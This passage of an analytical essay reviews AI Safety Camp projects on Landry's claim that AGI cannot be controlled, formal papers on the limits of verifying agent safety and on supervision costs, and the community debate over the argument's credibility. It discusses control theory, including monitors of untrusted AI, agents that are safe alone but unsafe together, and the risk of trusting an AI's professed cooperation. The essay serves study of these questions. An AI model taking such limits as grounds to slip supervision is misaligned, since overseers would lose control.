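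The thesis depends heavily on how the resources needed for control grow as an AGI gains components. If they grow linearly, an AGI with twice as many components needs twice as much control, and it could set aside a fixed share of its resources for it. If they double with every added component, ten more components multiply them by 1,024, and control soon needs more resources than the AGI has. If there is an abrupt transition, control works well up to some point and then fails. The proposal had set out to prove that control must fall short, so leaving all three possibilities open is a much weaker result, though a sensible one for a part-time team with about three months.

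Some members continued the work. Horizon Omega announced a *Limits to Control Workshop*, to be held at the University of Louisville, Kentucky, from 11 to 13 June 2025, which Ellen and Veron helped to organise. Veron was to present a framework and some engineered toy models of control. The title of Sandberg's talk on theoretical limits to control included the question "Do any of them actually tell us anything?" The suggested reading listed a forthcoming paper on control limits by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron, which Landry and Ellen did not co-author.

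One reader of the announcement asked whether the workshop would discuss AIs that want people to control them. Someone, apparently an organiser, replied that the planned talks were more about the environment in which an agent develops than about the agent itself. The respondent would not feel safe if control depended on an agent's cooperation without very strong reasons to believe it was honest. This standard is reasonable for people supervising an AI, but it fits Landry's argument less well, since that argument is about whether an AGI could control its own parts, even if it may have good goals.

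Searches in December 2026 found no paper by Sandberg, Kocoglu and Veron on the subject and no proceedings from the workshop, although the announcement had said that summaries and public materials would follow. They also found no paper recognisably by the outside mathematician, though it is hard to rule one out without a name. The team had promised a draft by April 2025 and may have kept that promise in private. The project was meant to let other researchers check the mathematics, which they can't do without a public text.

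None of the 27 projects AI Safety Camp listed for its 2026 camp continues the hashiness model. The closest in subject is Ihor Kendiukhov's plan to test how well different ways of supervising an untrusted AI work as it becomes more capable than the trusted AI that watches it. The project is experimental and concerns present-day kinds of AI, not self-sufficient machinery. Petillo, who wrote the nine-step version of the argument, proposed a model of the routes to an international treaty pausing AI development.

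### Formal results from outside the camp

In November 2026, two other researchers, Franco and Gershenson, published a mathematical paper on closely related questions, *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. They study agents that consist of a language model connected to a general-purpose computer, and they count an agent as unsafe if it ever instructs the computer to run a program from a dangerous class. This class includes every program that behaves the same way as a known dangerous one.

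Franco and Gershenson's central construction is an agent that has the computer run some harmless program and, if that program finishes, a dangerous one. The agent is unsafe exactly when the first program halts. A method that could always predict whether such an agent is safe would therefore solve Turing's halting problem, which is impossible. They also show that any program meant to sort all agents into safe and unsafe must fail, by constructing an agent that checks how the program classifies it and then does the opposite.

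These proofs have the exact definitions and checkable steps that Ellen wanted, but they prove only that no method judges every agent correctly, which is weaker than uncontainability. A cautious checker could still approve only the agents it can verify, though it would reject many safe ones. When Franco and Gershenson limit an agent's context, the values it handles and its running time, a general method does exist, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. This difficulty applies to the hardest cases, which designers may be able to avoid.

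Another of their results, closer to Landry's concerns, is that agents that are each provably safe alone can behave unsafely as a group. Landry and Petillo treat an AGI as a population of components that keep connecting in new ways, and checking each component of such a system separately would not be enough. The result does not show that the dangerous combinations will arise, or that selection will favour them.

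*A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (Li and Lu, 2026) addresses a question much like the camp's about costs. In their model, supervision needs constant investment because it decays over time, and it has to cover the system's range of behaviour. If coverage falls too far short, supervision decays faster. Under some conditions it then collapses abruptly, and rebuilding it takes far more investment than maintaining it would have. This collapse is one of the phase transitions mentioned in the camp's summary.

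Their result on costs is less favourable to Landry. The upper limit on the cost of supervision grows with the logarithm of the system's *scope*, the number of possible tasks it works on. Going from a thousand to a million possible tasks only doubles the limit. Greater capability within a fixed scope never raises the cost above that limit. Ellen expects the possible interactions among components to multiply exponentially, but if scope grew exponentially with the number of components, the limit would grow only linearly.

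That conclusion depends on the model's measure of cost, which Li and Lu make proportional to the number of bits needed to label a behaviour. This leaves out the work of finding out which label applies. For a hash-like function with high circuit complexity, the label "safe" or "unsafe" takes one bit, but finding the right one may take an enormous amount of computation. Li and Lu acknowledge that the result may fail if the range of behaviour grows differently from their formula, and they have not measured any deployed system. They also conclude that supervision has to come from outside the system and stay where the system's optimisation cannot affect it. An AGI restrained only by its own control mechanisms would not meet that condition.

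## How the projects were judged

Most of the public criticism addressed Landry's writing or Ellen's posts about it. Hardly anyone assessed the three teams' work, partly because the teams published so little.

### Christiano's verdict on one essay

Paul Christiano, a prominent AI alignment researcher, gave the harshest judgement in a comment on "Presumptive Listening", a post in which Ellen asked AI safety researchers to be patient with Landry's argument and advertised the coming 2023 project. Christiano wrote that "the entire scientific community would probably consider this writing to be crankery". He added that this might reflect a blind spot among scientists, and that the next step was probably to explain the argument more clearly.

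Christiano, who said he had done only a light reading, commented on a single essay by Landry, *Galois theory as applied to the hypothesis of AGI terminal extinction risk mitigation*. Landry wrote that it is "100% possible to know" today that aligning AGI is "100% impossible". He also mentioned "our proof" and compared its technique to Galois theory and Gödel's theorem. Christiano understood both and said he would welcome an argument of that type, but he found no proof in the essay and no link to one. He could not find a definition of "IM triple", a term the essay relies on. He thought the essay's appeals to the halting problem and Rice's theorem were "at best an allegory", with no mathematics behind them.

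In the passages Christiano quoted, Landry reasons that modelling has inherent limits, that engineering therefore has limits too, and that AI safety lies beyond them. The last step does not follow, because the existence of problems beyond engineering doesn't show that AI safety is one of them. Showing that would take something like the test in Galois theory, which specifies the allowed operations (arithmetic and taking roots) and determines whether they can solve a given equation. They can solve x⁵ − 2 = 0 but not x⁵ − x − 1 = 0, though a computer can approximate the solution of the second equation to any number of decimal places.

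Christiano also objected that the long-term effects of having a child are hard to predict, yet there are acceptable ways to have one. Ellen answered with step 7 of the argument, the conflict between the physical needs of machines and those of living things. This conflict does distinguish a machine from a child, but it does not show that limits on prediction alone make safety impossible.

Ellen accused Christiano of a double standard, because Christiano had himself written that it "feels" as though it should be possible to avoid serious misalignment. Neither Christiano nor Landry had a proof, but Christiano was describing a hope that guided his research, while Landry was claiming certainty. Landry replied that the "100%" wording was deliberate, meant to identify readers who cared more about social signalling than rigorous reasoning. If so, the dismissals are poor evidence of prejudice, because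 Landry had chosen words likely to provoke them.

### The 2024 funding debate

Remmelt Ellen and Linsefors (2024) announced on 24 January, in *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, that they were organising the ninth edition without funds and would not run a tenth unless donors paid for it. Thomas Kwa, an AI safety researcher, replied that the chance that funders had a good reason for turning the camp down was more than 30%. Most of Kwa's concerns were about the camp's participants and its small number of recent papers. But Kwa also asked why Ellen kept linking to writing by Landry that Kwa was 90% sure was "obvious crankery". In support, Kwa cited Christiano's sentence, without its qualifications, and a post that readers had voted down to −46.

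Kwa originally asked why Ellen kept "posting things" that others had ridiculed, which blurred the difference between Ellen's work and Landry's. Kwa later edited the question, naming Landry and explaining doubts about Ellen's ability to tell crankery from good research. This was a fair question about someone who helped choose the camp's projects. But Kwa admitted to not understanding Ellen's answer to Christiano, and was relying partly on other people's opinions to avoid depending on a possibly biased judgement, so the debate added little independent evidence about Landry's argument.

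Ellen called Christiano's remark "somewhat hyperbolic" and asked Kwa to consider whether the reply to it was relevant and well reasoned. For anyone who wanted "social proof", Ellen added that Landry had received $170,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Sandberg had discussed the argument with Landry for six hours. Ellen also conceded that some of the linked posts were not polished enough and guided readers poorly through the reasoning.

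Peter Barnett, who had taken part in the 2021 camp, similarly thought Ellen's posts did not look careful, and worried that newcomers to the camp might not know how fringe the views in them were within AI safety. Barnett still thought the camp was probably good on net. Ellen accepted the complaint about the posts from early 2023 and pointed out that a summary published later that year had received 47 upvotes. The votes suggest that Ellen had become better at explaining the argument, but they don't establish whether it is sound.

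Lucius Bushnaq, who took part in the spring 2022 edition and had just given the camp €5,000, agreed with part of the criticism. Bushnaq wrote that Ellen had been posting "cranky technical stuff" during that edition too, but that the program "was still fantastic." Bushnaq's project from that camp had grown into ongoing work at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. This is good evidence that Ellen's views did not stop the camp from training researchers. Linsefors pointed out that most projects were in the part of the programme that Ellen did not review.

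Funders had other reasons for declining to fund the camp. Oliver Habryka, who assessed the 2023 edition for the Long-Term Future Fund, recommended against a grant because few of the proposed projects or their leaders seemed promising. Habryka's explanation covered the edition as a whole and did not single out the project on Landry's argument. In a later fundraising round, though, Habryka named Ellen as the main reason for not supporting the camp and described Ellen's arguments as incomprehensible and overconfident. Open Philanthropy also declined to fund the camp, and the head of the team that made the decision said the organisers' involvement in Stop AI protests had played no part in it.

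### Critics who had read more

Some critics had spent much more time on the argument than Christiano had. During the 2022 camp, Bushnaq debated it with Ellen and Landry in a shared document. According to Ellen, Bushnaq held that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to control any effect that evolution could select for. Bushnaq found Landry's arguments unconvincing, could not get this across to Ellen, and eventually stopped because the discussion had become draining. Bushnaq said that another researcher, Quintin Pope, had not got through to Ellen either.

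Ellen replied that calling an argument unconvincing is not a counterargument, and considered both critics' assumptions unsound. Ellen was right that Bushnaq's remark does not refute the argument. But Bushnaq and Pope are evidence against the explanation that critics disagree because they never took the time to engage.

The sceptic who predicted that the 2025 team would prove something like Rice's theorem had read about fifty pages of articles on Landry's website. The sceptic found the articles "reasonably coherent" but often oddly worded and far too confident, and thought they misused technical words such as "entropy". The sceptic also skimmed a 134-page version of *An Immanent Metaphysics*, the 517-page book that sets out Landry's underlying philosophy, and could make no sense of it. The sceptic still didn't expect a paper by Landry and Sandberg to be crankery, but predicted that it would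 prove a theorem whose premises were too strong for it to have much relevance to AI.

### What the support shows

The figure of $170,000 for Landry comes from Ellen rather than from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's published list of recommended grants. This money is separate from the fund's support for the camp. According to *Funding Case: AI Safety Camp*, $99,000 of the camp's support remained for participants' stipends.

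A grant can make sense even if the funder expects the argument to fail. A sound proof would redirect the whole field, so even a small chance of one might justify paying for an investigation. Ellen made a similar point to Kwa, asking about the other 5% if there was a 95% chance that the reasoning was unsound. The grant is evidence that somebody thought Landry's work was worth investigating, but only weak evidence that the argument is correct.

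Sandberg's involvement counts for more, because he followed the reasoning closely enough to build a model from it. Ellen asked why Sandberg would work with Landry if Landry were a crank. He also said Sandberg could explain what Landry had meant in a post that one commenter described as "stream of consciousness". This suggests that a patient expert can recover ideas from Landry's prose. But Sandberg had written with Landry before, and Ellen credited him with examining only the part about insufficient control. Building a model also need not mean that Sandberg accepted the argument, because researchers sometimes formalise conjectures to find out whether they are false.

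Ellen mentioned another sympathetic reader, Jim Rutt, a former chair of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems. Rutt is usually suspicious of metaphysics but read Landry's book and recorded a three-part interview with Landry. Rutt's interest is a recommendation of the philosophy, but it hardly bears on whether anyone can control AGI.

Linsefors had worked closely with Ellen and joined long calls about the argument. In January 2024, Linsefors was still trying to understand why Ellen believed alignment to be impossible, and thought alignment was "probably technically possible". Linsefors welcomed projects to slow AI down anyway, because even a solvable problem takes time to solve.

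In *What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, Petillo reports that he had first misunderstood the central claim and that he became less sceptical as he understood it better. This supports the complaint that readers misjudge the argument at first sight, but it is one person's experience, and Petillo did not say how sceptical he had been or still was. One commenter thought he had made a good case that the argument was plausible, but wanted a stronger case before treating it as likely to matter.

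### Ellen's explanation for the dismissals

In "Presumptive Listening", Ellen describes at first reacting much as the critics did. Landry's first draft seemed ambiguous and suspiciously confident, and Ellen kept putting it aside until a mutual contact encouraged another look. During a three-hour call, some of Landry's answers made sense and others sounded like "a word salad", with terms that seemed defined only by one another. Landry dismissed many follow-up questions as side issues. After months of checking, Ellen came to think Landry's definitions were sensible and had seemed strange only because they were unfamiliar.

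Ellen then wrote seven summaries, and each needed a lot of one-to-one clarification before even a few patient readers could follow it. In the 2024 debate, Ellen said people struggle with an argument when its author is unknown, its steps are counterintuitive and its conclusion is unwelcome. Ellen thought people might manage two of these obstacles, but Landry's argument had all three.

This explanation is plausible, and some misreadings did occur. One critic accused Ellen of claiming a full mathematical proof, when Ellen had claimed only that Landry had reasoned in a different kind of formal language. But Landry's use of "our proof" had encouraged this misreading, and Ellen said that they later switched to "formal reasoning" for this reason. Ellen defended the older usage by pointing out that engineers verify software without ordinary mathematical notation. But the engineers' methods have published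 rules that allow a stranger, or a computer, to check every step, and Landry's reasoning would need such rules for the comparison to support calling it a proof.

Ellen's account of changing sides is also hard to interpret. Ellen may have come to understand the argument better over time, or months of effort may have made its assumptions feel natural. Ellen reported that most of the dozens of AI safety researchers who discussed the argument one to one were immediately sceptical and then found reasons to stop. The few who continued are not a representative sample, so their growing interest does not show which explanation is right.

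### Asking readers to understand first

Because of this experience, the 2025 proposal asked applicants to "hold back on trying to find flaws" until they understood the hashiness model accurately, since they would otherwise probably attack a version that nobody held. Applicants did not have to accept the model as true without evidence, but they did have to trust that it was worth their time. The proposal acknowledged that it could offer no good evidence of this in advance.

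This is a reasonable request to make of members of a small team, because someone who starts writing a proof before understanding the definitions will probably prove the wrong thing.

It works less well as a rule for outside critics. A reader can find a mistake in one of the nine steps of Petillo's summary without mastering them all, and raising an objection is often the quickest way to learn what a step means. Someone also has to decide when a critic has understood the model. If Landry and Ellen decide, they may mistake continued disagreement for misunderstanding.

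Reviewing the argument also takes a lot of time. If a dozen reviewers each needed eight hours of conversation, as Sandberg did, that would take 96 hours, and none of them could work independently of the people whose argument they were checking. A reviewer also has to choose among many unorthodox theories, most of which would be important if true. Ellen's point about the remaining 5% applies to all of these theories, so it does not explain why a reviewer should begin with Landry's.

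Ellen and Landry often compare their position to that of Gödel, whose work was also strange to his first readers. But Gödel published a complete proof in 1931 that other logicians could check without his help. John von Neumann heard him announce the result in 1930 and derived a further theorem from it before the paper appeared.

Petillo's post is a better precedent for meeting the request. It let readers criticise numbered steps in public and find the main crux without a long call with Landry.
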